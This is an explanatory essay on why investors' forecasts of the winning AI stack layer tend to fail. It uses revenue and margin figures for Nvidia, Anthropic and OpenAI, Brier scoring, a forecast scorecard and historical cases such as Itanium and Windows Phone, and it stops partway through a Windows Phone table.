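# Why investors' forecasts of the winning AI layer tend to fail, and what forecasting research says about them

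## What it means to forecast a winning layer

An AI product reaches its user through a chain of suppliers. A chip company designs the processors, a cloud provider installs them in data centres and rents them out, another company trains a model on the rented machines, and a fourth may build the model into a product that a lawyer or programmer pays for. People in the industry call the chain the stack and each level a layer. Investors have published forecasts of which layer will end up with most of the money since at least January 2023, when Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023) asked in *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?* where value would accrue.

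Investors commit a lot of capital based on such forecasts, but the wording makes them hard to check. "Win", "value" and "applications" each have several reasonable meanings, and a forecast can be right under one and wrong under another. Measuring how often these forecasts fail requires defining the terms first and then choosing a scoring method.

### Layers, categories and companies

The AI industry is usually divided into three layers. The infrastructure layer covers chips, data centres and cloud services. It includes Nvidia, which had about 90% of the 2023 market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The model layer consists of model makers, which train and sell general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. The application layer consists of companies that sell finished products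 that run on AI models, often another company's. One example is Harvey, which sells software to law firms.

Other classifications divide the AI stack into more layers, and the big firms work across several layers in all of them. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) count five layers and find that the largest listed US firms in AI worked in about two of them in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Google's parent, Alphabet, designs chips, rents out cloud computing, trains models and sells applications, so it's not obvious what "the model layer will win" implies for a company like Alphabet.

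Forecasts also differ in scope. Some pick a whole layer, some pick an application category, such as coding tools, legal software or AI companions, and some pick a single company. Being right about one doesn't guarantee being right about another. Coding tools could become an enormous category while most of the money goes to Anthropic, which sells its own coding product as well as the models its rivals' products run on. A layer can also do well while the company an investor picked within it fails.

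Investors mostly buy companies, so a forecast about a layer is only part of the bet. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 60% chance that applications will be the most profitable layer, a 50% chance that coding will be the largest category if so, and a 30% chance that a particular start-up will lead coding if both are true. The chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9%. The start-up might still do fine if the layer forecast is wrong, but its success would then have other causes.

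### Four measures of winning

Revenue is the easiest measure to find. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice the figure of a year earlier. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so Nvidia's revenue was nearly seven times as large. But Anthropic's revenue grew faster. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that its revenue for the first half of 2026 was roughly 13.5 times that of a year earlier.

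Gross profit is the revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, and gross margin is that amount as a share of revenue. For a company that sells AI products, most of that cost is computing. Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter was 74.8%, which gave it a gross profit of about $87 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, which leaves about 52% of revenue. This figure only roughly approximates gross margin, because model makers also need computing to train new models.

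The choice of measure matters even more for profit and cash flow. For the same six months of 2026, Nolan reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion and $3.9 billion in cash from operations. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares. A forecast that model makers "won't make money" was therefore right or wrong for that half-year depending on the measure used.

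Market value, the total price of a company's shares, reflects what buyers expect of future profits, so it can change a lot without any change in the business. On 30 October 2026, Apple passed Nvidia as the world's most valuable company, at $5.03 trillion against $4.93 trillion, even though Apple's own shares fell that day. Nvidia's fell further, amid the worry about AI spending described in The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026). Market value also covers a whole firm, and Frost and colleagues don't try to divide it among layers, so nobody can tell from Apple's $5 trillion how much any AI layer is worth.

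An investor's return also depends on the price paid. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83, and they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives the closing price as $97.17. By the close, investors who got shares at the offer price had made 17%, while those who bought the same company's shares at the opening trade had lost about 13%.

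Over longer periods, the company that adds the most market value is often not the one with the highest return. A firm that grows from $4 trillion to $5 trillion adds $1 trillion in value and earns its shareholders 25%. A start-up that grows from $10 billion to $30 billion adds only $20 billion but triples its shareholders' money, if it issues no new shares along the way. A venture capital fund cares about return, while an economist asking who dominates the industry cares about market value.

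### Following $100 through the stack

Revenue has a further problem when the question is about layers: the same money shows up several times. Take an invented customer who pays $100 for an AI product. Bornstein and colleagues estimated that application companies spent 20–40% of revenue on running and adapting models, and that model makers spent about half of theirs on cloud services. The estimate is from early 2023, but Anthropic's 48% in the second quarter of 2026 suggests that the second number, at least, is still a fair guess. With 30% and 50%, the $100 travels like this:

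| Company | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $30 | $70 |
| Model maker | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Cloud provider | $15 | – | $15 |
| Total | $145 | $45 | $100 |

The three companies report $145 of revenue between them, though the customer spent only $100. The right-hand column adds up properly. It is a simple version of value capture, the share of the money in a market that a company or layer keeps. (Each company still has to pay wages and other costs out of its share, and the cloud provider has to pay for electricity and chips.)

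If the application company passes on $80 instead of $30, as it might when its product is little more than a resold model, it still has the highest revenue in the chain, at $100. But it keeps $20, while the model maker and the cloud provider keep $40 each. If model makers pass on half of what they receive, an application company that spends more than two-thirds of its revenue on models keeps less than the model maker. So a forecast that applications will win can be true on revenue and false on gross profit.

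Chips complicate the accounting because cloud providers buy them years before customers have paid for their use. Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, $60.1 billion came from hyperscale customers, the largest operators of data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Nvidia's revenue is largely those companies' investment spending. Some of the money at the bottom of the stack came from venture investors rather than customers. Bornstein and colleagues estimate that model-training start-ups spent up to 80–90% of their early venture funding with cloud providers. Some of the money is committed but not yet paid. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, and Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that by value, whatever its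 sales turn out to be. High infrastructure revenue today is therefore weak evidence about which layer will keep customers' money once the building slows down.

A company in the stack may also sell through its competitors. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan notes, and all three compete with Anthropic for users. If a customer pays $100 on a marketplace that takes a $10 fee, the model maker's revenue could be $100 or $90, depending on the accounting treatment. Anyone comparing two companies' revenues needs to know which treatment each uses.

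None of these sums includes the benefit to the customer, who may have been willing to pay far more than $100. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Such a fall can leave users much better off without making model makers any richer. Users' bills may not fall, though, because AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do.

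### Turning a thesis into a question

A strategic forecast is a broad prediction over several years about which layer, platform or category will win. *Is AI Really Eating the World?* (2025), an essay on the technology analyst Benedict Evans's view of AI, contains a typical example. The forecast is that models will become interchangeable, with "value flowing up the AI value chain to applications". This could well be right, but it has no date, no measure of value and no rule for deciding which companies count as applications, so someone who believes it in 2026 can still believe it in 2036 almost whatever happens.

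A narrow question asks about one measurable event, with a fixed date and a stated rule for deciding the answer. Here is one way to narrow the thesis:

> Will US-listed application companies together report more gross profit for 2028 than US-listed model makers, according to annual reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by 30 June 2029?

The question needs a few rules. An application company might be one that earns at least 80% of its revenue from finished AI products and doesn't sell access to general-purpose models of its own. A model maker might be one that earns at least 80% of its revenue from its own models, including products it builds on them. Under these definitions, Microsoft and Alphabet fall in neither group. If either group has no company that has filed a report by the deadline, the question is void. For someone answering in December 2026, the horizon (the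 time between making the forecast and learning whether it was right) is about two and a half years.

Asking for a full year's reported revenue avoids an ambiguity common in AI. Companies and journalists often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, extrapolated to a full year. Multiplying Anthropic's quarterly revenue by four gives about $19 billion for the first quarter of 2026, $46 billion for the second and $67 billion for the third. When revenue grows that fast, "annual revenue" can mean very different amounts unless the question defines it.

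The narrow version of the question leaves out private companies and the giants that span several layers, which may be where much of the money is. The answer could therefore be "no" even if applications did very well inside Microsoft. However, the OECD notes that market-share data for models are hard to get, so there might be no source that could settle a more complete question.

### Keeping score

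A forecaster can answer a narrow question with a probability. The natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in similar past cases. If three of ten comparable companies kept their lead for five years, the base rate is 30%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about an eleventh should give it a 30% chance of doing the same.

The standard way to score probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters at the US Weather Bureau no reason to say anything other than what they believed. For yes/no questions, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the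 event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who says 90% ten times and is right seven times scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. Had the forecaster said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21. In general, if the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse.

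A raw score is hard to interpret, because some questions are easier than others. The skill score compares the forecaster with a simple benchmark, such as always stating the base rate:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ benchmark's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, and one who only matches the benchmark gets 0. A negative score means the benchmark did better, and there is no lower limit, according to *Probabilistic Skill Scores*, a guide for weather forecasters from the Developmental Testbed Center. The person above who said 90% and was right seven times in ten has a skill score of 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.21, or about −0.19, against a benchmark of always saying 70%.

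Brier's own example had ten rain forecasts, and it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, and saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill score is about 0.55. Both of Brier's numbers are on a scale from 0 to 2 because he added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain". For yes/no questions, this is always twice the simpler score, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows, and the doubling cancels out in the skill score. The skill score still depends on the benchmark, and nobody knew in advance that it would rain three times in ten. A forecaster who relied on a historical rate of 20% would have scored 0.44, and against that benchmark the skill score rises to 0.57.

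Brier's longer version suits questions such as which of the three layers will have the largest gross profit in 2028. Giving each layer a one-third chance scores 0.67 whatever happens. An investor who gives applications 80% and the other layers 10% each scores 0.06 if applications win and 1.46 if they don't. An investor who regularly makes forecasts that confident has to be right about 57% of the time to beat the score from giving each layer an equal chance.

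Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Brier checked it on 85 rain forecasts by grouping them by stated probability. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time, so those forecasts were badly overconfident. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, because a forecaster who always repeats the correct base rate is perfectly calibrated but has a skill score of zero. Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts, since even a well-calibrated person who says 90% will be wrong one time in ten.

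## What investors predicted about AI, and how the predictions stand

Investors' forecasts about the AI stack rarely include probabilities or dates, so nobody can give them a Brier score. A cruder method is to split each forecast into separate claims, choose a measure for each, and compare the claims with figures for late 2026. The forecasts here come from three venture capital firms that published their reasoning (Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Foundation Capital) and from two arguments that circulated much more widely. Three firms are too few to estimate a failure rate, and firms that write well-known essays may not be typical investors.

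### Andreessen Horowitz names no winner

Andreessen Horowitz published the essay by Bornstein and two colleagues on 19 January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The three had spent a year meeting start-up founders and people working on AI at large companies. They found that infrastructure suppliers were "likely the biggest winners in this market so far" and were taking most of the money flowing through the stack.

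Application companies were growing fast, and at least three categories (image generation, copywriting and code writing) had passed $100 million in annualized revenue. But many of these companies struggled to keep customers or to offer anything their rivals didn't. A few had gross margins as high as 90%, but 50–60% was more common because they paid for computing every time someone used their product. Most model makers hadn't reached large commercial scale.

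"Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?" described the market as it stood, but concluded that it was unclear where value would accrue. It looked in each layer for a moat, an advantage that keeps competitors out for a long time, and found only ordinary ones, such as having more money or more salespeople. Applications ran on similar models, model makers trained similar designs on similar data, cloud providers rented out the same Nvidia chips, and rival chip designers used the same factories. The paper therefore expected "many, many players" and healthy competition at every level.

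They hedged on models in particular. They wrote that low revenue "may be just a temporary phenomenon" and that OpenAI could become a massive business. But they also wrote that anyone could host an openly released model without paying to train it, that rivals were catching up with OpenAI, and that the largest customers might start building their own models. A reader in 2023 could have cited the essay in support of almost any view of the model layer. They were firmer about cloud computing, where they were "strong believers" that specialist providers would take market share from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though they didn't say how much or by when.

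That August, the firm's partners considered whether new companies or old ones would win. Casado and Wang (2023) argued in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* that most of the money from earlier kinds of AI had gone to established companies such as Google and Meta, and that start-ups had begun to threaten such companies' profits only with generative AI. Lauten and George (2023), in *The Race to Capture Value*, compared AI with the moves from mainframes to personal computers, from desktop to mobile and from companies' own servers to the cloud. They argued that new eras tend to bring new winners and that AI was about to start a new era.

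The firm looks right on that question so far. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. But Bornstein and colleagues counted hundreds of start-ups entering the field in 2023, so these two are weak evidence of how a typical one would do. The start-ups also haven't displaced the older companies. Apple and Nvidia were each worth about $5 trillion in October 2026.

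### Sequoia grades its own predictions

*Generative AI*, Sequoia's first essay on the subject, appeared on 19 September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It predicted that the best companies would benefit from a data flywheel, in which more users produce more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. If that were true, an early leader would be hard to catch.

A year later, Sequoia publicly reviewed its predictions, which few investors do. In *Generative AI's Act Two*, it still called the flywheel "somewhat true", especially where data are specialised and hard to get, but it now thought data moats were generally "on shaky ground". Sequoia argued that the data an application company collects wouldn't keep rivals out, and that the next generation of models might wipe out any advantage the data had given. It concluded that the moat lay in a company's customers.

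Sequoia had also predicted that model makers would specialise in research and scale, and application companies in product design. By September 2023 this hadn't fully happened, and the most successful products had come from companies that built both the model and the application. Sequoia acknowledged this but kept the prediction. Three years later it still hasn't come true, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell finished products as well as models, but it can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline.

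The 2023 essay also warned that many AI companies had no lasting advantage and hadn't found a product that enough people wanted, and Sequoia called the general excitement unsustainable. That may still prove true, but investment and valuations have grown enormously in the three years since. An investor who stayed out of AI because of that claim would have missed nearly all of the growth.

In *Generative AI's Act o1*, published on 9 October 2024, Sequoia described the model layer as "stabilizing in an equilibrium" with four groups remaining: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business with Anthropic, Meta, and Google with DeepMind. Sequoia wrote that only companies with vast capital could still compete, though the fight was "far from over". According to Two by Two's summary, the essay advised investors to look to the application layer, where companies could build products for particular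 fields on top of models that had learned to reason.

The list of names has held up fairly well, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still among the leaders in 2026. The predicted equilibrium has not held up. Anthropic now sells through Microsoft and Google as well as Amazon, so the pairs no longer describe who is allied with whom. According to a Reuters report published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, with $11.5 billion against $6.7 billion. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Most of them aren't serious rivals to OpenAI, but the number of developers offering the best performance at one or more price points rose from 2 to 8 over about three years. A developer typically stays in that group for only a few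 months.

### Commodity models and thin wrappers

The most common argument against investing in model makers is that models will become a commodity, a product that buyers treat as interchangeable and choose on price. It has four steps:

1. Several companies train models on similar data with similar methods, so the models end up about equally good.
2. Customers can switch from one model to another at little cost.
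3. Model makers therefore cut prices until they are close to the cost of computing.
4. The profit goes to another layer, usually applications.

In early 2023, Bornstein and colleagues called the first step a common belief but noted that application developers still saw clear leaders. Later that year, Sequoia reported progress on the second step, as customers were setting up their systems to work with any vendor's model. The fourth step, that value will flow up to applications, is the forecast in the 2025 essay on Benedict Evans's view of AI.

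Another popular argument is that applications will struggle. A "thin wrapper" is a product that adds little to someone else's model, perhaps a text box and some instructions. Rivals can rent the same model and copy the product within weeks, and the model maker or an established software company can add it as a feature. Bornstein and colleagues raised this risk by asking which AI products would become companies and which Microsoft and Google would absorb.

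Both arguments could be right about weak profits, but they conflict over who has the stronger bargaining position. If models are interchangeable, an application company can threaten to switch suppliers to get a lower price. If applications are interchangeable, the model maker can raise its price or sell directly to customers. If both are interchangeable, the money goes to infrastructure suppliers, or customers get lower prices. So evidence that models are getting cheaper supports the case for applications but isn't enough to establish it.

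### How much revenue do the model makers have?

Checking these arguments requires revenue figures, and those reported for OpenAI conflicted in the autumn of 2026. In mid-August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put annualized revenue at more than $40 billion, about twice the level at the end of 2025. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion.

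OpenAI's revenue figure fell by $20 billion in nine days because the two figures count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic records the full price of such sales as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of them. Investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so they were given one that counted these sales in full, and the press reported that figure. Both methods comply with US accounting rules but reflect different views of which company is the real seller.

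Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion as of 31 October 2026, the latest figure available. Anthropic annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to calculate it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which summarises the company's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic cautions that the figure is neither revenue under standard accounting rules nor a forecast. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reports that the figure was $10 billion lower a month earlier, or about $71 billion.

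That allows a rough comparison on equal terms. According to a Reuters analysis published by KSL, Anthropic's cloud partners keep about 16% of what customers pay through them, and those sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If that proportion still roughly holds, counting only Anthropic's share of those sales lowers its total revenue by about 8%.

| Run rate, September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
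|---|---|---|
| Counting partner sales in full | nearly $70 billion | about $71 billion |
| Counting only the model maker's share | almost $50 billion | about $65 billion (estimate) |

The two companies were almost level under the first method, and Anthropic was ahead by about 30% under the second. The method matters much more for OpenAI, whose run rate rises by about 40% when partner sales count in full. A forecast of which model maker would lead in September 2026 would have needed to specify the method.

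OpenAI's growth has since stalled. Its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). In October, the company expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026). If that target uses OpenAI's usual method, it requires a 40% increase in December alone. Anthropic's sources told Reuters to expect $100 billion by year-end, which required adding $19 billion in November and December, after adding $10 billion in October. Insiders made both forecasts about their own companies, only a few months ahead, and OpenAI's already looks unlikely to be met.

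### Prices fell and revenue soared

The third step of the commodity argument has held up well. The OECD's price index fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, with sharp drops for every kind of use, including coding. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's strong third quarter partly to "aggressive price cuts".

Over roughly the same period, the model makers' revenue grew rapidly. Anthropic's rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's nearly tripled over the same year, to $10 billion.

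For revenue to rise while prices fell, the quantity sold must have grown faster than the price dropped. After an 80% price cut, a seller needs five times the volume to earn the same revenue. OpenAI's run rate grew about eightfold, from $6 billion in 2024 to about $50 billion in September 2026. If its prices had followed the OECD index, its customers would have been buying about 40 times as much quality-adjusted output. Use clearly grew a great deal, but the real multiple is uncertain because the index covers the whole market for models accessed through the cloud, while OpenAI also earns a lot from subscriptions at fixed monthly prices.

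AI agents, which use far more text per task than chatbots, are probably part of the explanation. Most of Anthropic's revenue now comes from charging for tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

Anthropic's prospectus estimates that price cuts that came with new models, together with contract discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. Total revenue still rose by about $5.4 billion. With the same sales volume and no price reductions, it would have risen by about $6 billion, so lower prices reduced the growth by about a tenth.

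The prediction that falling prices would keep model makers small was therefore wrong, at least up to late 2026. The forecast that they won't earn good profits is still unresolved. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Excluding share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, its margin was 15%, down from 19% in the previous quarter. OpenAI is in a weaker position. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted losses grew in the same quarter and that the Wall Street Journal judged it to be far from profitability.

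Anthropic mainly blames its thinner margin on computing capacity that it rented on short contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term deals. So most of the lost margin went to suppliers lower in the stack, which fits poorly with the commodity argument.

### Infrastructure stayed ahead

In January 2023, Bornstein and colleagues called Nvidia perhaps the biggest winner so far, based on $3.8 billion of data-centre revenue in one quarter. Four years later, Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the same quarter was $107.6 billion, 28 times as much. Its gross profit that quarter was about $87 billion, more than three times the combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

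Bornstein and colleagues called infrastructure "lucrative, durable, and seemingly defensible", but they never predicted that it would stay ahead. They asked what would happen to prices once chips were no longer scarce. Nearly four years later, that question is still open because capacity is evidently still scarce enough for Anthropic to pay a premium for it. Their expectation of healthy competition at all levels also looks doubtful for infrastructure. Nvidia had a 90% share of graphics processors in 2023, and the OECD reports that three companies had 74% of the cloud market that year. Those figures are too old to show whether specialist clouds have since gained market share.

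The investment that drives infrastructure revenue is still growing. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. About half falls due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes. With such contracts, suppliers can expect strong sales for years, provided their customers can keep paying.

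### Application companies grew, but their margins are mostly unknown

Products built on other companies' models can become sizeable businesses, contrary to the simplest version of the thin-wrapper argument. In November 2025 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, announced that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. Harvey, which makes legal software, had announced $100 million that August. In early 2023 only a few entire categories of AI product had reached $100 million. These figures are a year old, and both companies have probably grown substantially since.

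Revenue doesn't show who keeps the money, though, and neither announcement included a gross margin. Bornstein and colleagues expected application companies' margins to improve as models became cheaper to run, which seems reasonable if each task needs a fixed amount of computing. But if the price per token falls by 80% while a new agent uses ten times as many tokens per task, the cost per task doubles (0.2 × 10 = 2), and the application company has to raise its prices, limit usage or accept a lower margin. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without audited accounts from a good number of application companies.

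### The 2026 case for applications

Some investors argue that the advantage is now moving to applications, whatever happened in the first few years. Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in business software, makes this argument at length in *AI's winner-take-all era is over* (2026).

The firm's argument starts with competition among model makers. A year earlier, it had seemed possible that one company would pull away from the rest. By 2026, four rich companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) were strong at different kinds of task, so none led in everything, and Microsoft, Apple and Meta were not far behind. Chinese developers offered models that anyone could download, at much lower prices. DeepSeek's latest model came close to Anthropic's Opus on a widely used programming test for a fraction of the cost. A leading model looks ordinary within a year, and rivals can reproduce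 some of its abilities by training on its output.

Customers had begun to examine their AI spending. Uber had reportedly spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, and finance chiefs were asking what such spending had achieved. Data platforms such as Databricks and Snowflake responded to the wider choice of models by letting customers switch models without rebuilding everything around them. Governments were also starting to decide who could use the most capable models, which made it riskier to depend on one supplier.

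On this view, the model is replaceable and the lasting value is in the product around it. A good product becomes part of how a company works and builds up what Foundation Capital calls a context graph, roughly a record of how the customer's staff and software have reached their decisions. Model makers and the older systems that store companies' sales or personnel data don't usually collect this record. The software that coordinates the work can, and each year of use makes that software harder to replace. The firm therefore expects application companies to build most of the value "in this phase of the AI era".

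Several events later in 2026 fit this account. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and it gave up revenue through discounts. OpenAI cut its prices and then stopped growing for two months. If such a slowdown continued while application companies grew and kept good margins, Foundation Capital's prediction would look right.

The OECD's data are good evidence for the first half of the argument, that no single model maker will take the whole market, but that doesn't establish the second half. Cheaper models help every application company, and competition may force them to pass the saving on to customers. An application company keeps the saving only if it has something its rivals can't copy, so the argument depends on whether they can copy the context graph.

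Sequoia predicted a similar advantage, the data flywheel, in 2022 and had largely given up on it a year later. Foundation Capital's version is somewhat stronger. Sequoia worried that better models would make an application's data unnecessary, but even a better model can't be used to work out why a particular customer approved a particular exception without a record of the decision. The customer might insist on owning that record, though, or let a model maker's product build up the same one. Foundation Capital itself points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring experts in law, finance and health care and moving steadily into finished products. If one of those products wins, it isn't obvious whether to count that as a win for the model layer or the application layer.

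The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because "this phase" has no end date and the value a company builds may end up with somebody else. The question about 2028 gross profit in the previous section would be one fair test of it.

### The scorecard

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "So far" marks forecasts without a deadline, whose status could still change.

| Claim | Measure | Status |
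|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure is ahead so far (Bornstein and colleagues, 2023) | Revenue and gross profit | Right when written, and still true |
| Most model makers lack commercial scale, perhaps temporarily (Bornstein and colleagues, 2023) | Revenue | Right when written; the hedge was right about OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Healthy competition at every level (Bornstein and colleagues, 2023) | Developers at the frontier; market shares | Right for models so far; doubtful for chips and cloud |
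| Specialist clouds will take share from the big three (Bornstein and colleagues, 2023) | Share of cloud revenue | Not scored, for lack of recent figures |
| AI start-ups can threaten established companies (Casado and Wang, 2023) | Revenue and market value | Right so far for two model makers |
| A data flywheel protects the best companies (Sequoia, 2022) | Sequoia's own review | Largely withdrawn in 2023 |
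| Model makers and application companies will separate (Sequoia, 2022 and 2023) | Who sells the leading products | Wrong so far |
| Excitement about AI is unsustainable (Sequoia, 2023) | Investment and valuations | Wrong so far |
| The model layer is settling around four groups (Sequoia, 2024) | Names, ranking and alliances of the leaders | Mostly right on names, wrong on stability |
| Models will become much cheaper (commodity argument) | OECD price index | Right |
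| Cheap models will keep model makers small (commodity argument) | Revenue | Wrong so far |
| Cheap models will keep model makers' profits low (commodity argument) | Gross and operating margins | Too early to score |
| Thin wrappers can't grow large | Revenue | Wrong for Cursor, if it counts as one |
| Thin wrappers can't keep what they earn | Gross margin | Not scored, for lack of accounts |
| Most value will be built in applications (Foundation Capital, 2026) | Gross profit by layer | Too early to score |

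Counting the rows would give a misleading success rate, because splitting or merging the claims would change it. Some of the correct claims were also easy to make, since the first two describe the market of January 2023 and falling prices are normal in computing.

A better test is whether the forecasts beat persistence, the assumption that things will stay as they are. Someone who assumed in January 2023 that the ranking of the layers wouldn't change would have been right about infrastructure and badly wrong about model makers. Bornstein and colleagues did a little better, because they left open the possibility that model makers would grow very large. Investors who followed the commodity argument to its conclusion were right about prices but did no better than persistence on model makers' revenue.

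Most of the missing evidence is about profit. Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts as a listed company, and OpenAI aims to list its shares in the first half of 2027. Investors will then be able to follow both companies' margins each quarter. The claims about applications will take longer to check, because checking them also requires audited figures from companies like Cursor and Harvey.

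## Earlier predictions of winning platforms in computing and on the internet

Most forecasts about the AI stack can't be judged yet, but older forecasts about computers, phones and the internet can. The most precise came from market-research firms such as IDC and Gartner, which sell forecasts with figures and dates to technology companies and investors. These firms don't bet their own money on their forecasts, so their record is only indirect evidence about investors, but they were trying to answer much the same question of which competing technology would win the market.

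### Itanium

Around 2000, Intel's ordinary server chips handled data in 32-bit pieces, which limited how much memory a program could use. Intel and Hewlett-Packard (HP) had developed Itanium, a 64-bit processor without that limit. Its design was entirely new, so programs written for Intel's existing chips had to be rewritten or ran slowly.

In 2000, just before the first Itanium chip went on sale, IDC forecast that Itanium servers would bring in $28 billion in 2004. They brought in $1.4 billion, about 95% less. According to Neowin's *Intel misses Itanium sales mark by $26.6bn*, the forecast depended on spending at the level of the dot-com boom, flawless work by Intel and wide support for the chip. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reports slightly higher 2004 sales of $1.5 billion from 33,623 servers, about triple the $479 million in 2003.

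The end of the boom hurt Itanium, but a rival product did more lasting damage. AMD, Intel's main competitor, released Opteron, a 64-bit chip that also ran the old 32-bit programs well. Customers could buy one as an ordinary upgrade and move their software later, or never. Opteron's sales soon passed those of the much older Itanium, according to The Register's *Intel and IDC at odds over Itanium's future*. Intel at first belittled AMD's approach and then copied it (Johnston 2006, *IDC*). People who expected servers to move beyond 32 bits were right, but they wrongly assumed that the move required a new kind of chip.

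IDC repeatedly lowered its Itanium forecast and pushed back the date, so the large market was three to five years away each time. In early 2004, it cut its figure for 2007 from $8.7 billion to $7.5 billion. Two years later, the IDC report *Customer Perceptions of the Future of Itanium* (Bailey, Del Prete and colleagues, 2006) forecast $6.6 billion for 2009, which required average growth of 36% a year from 2004.

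The 2006 forecast came with a survey of about 500 American IT professionals. Almost 24% of their organizations had bought an Itanium server, and more than a third of the respondents who knew the chip said they were very likely to buy one within 18 months. However, 61% of the respondents were HP customers, and HP was replacing its older processors with Itanium. Only 13% of the others had bought one. Bailey and colleagues acknowledged that Itanium's future depended on winning over customers beyond HP, so the overall average was a poor guide to its prospects.

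### Windows Phone

In early 2011, Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian, the operating system on its smartphones, with Microsoft's Windows Phone. Within weeks, IDC and Gartner both forecast that Windows Phone would have about a fifth of the world market in 2015. Global Nerdy (2012), a blog by a former Microsoft employee, reproduces both sets of figures. The last column below shows Gartner's (2015) count for July to September 2015.

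| Operating system | IDC's forecast for 2015 | Gartner's forecast for 2015 | Gartner's count, third quarter of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 45.4% | 48.8% | 84.7% |
| Windows Phone | 20.9% | 19.5% | 1.7% |
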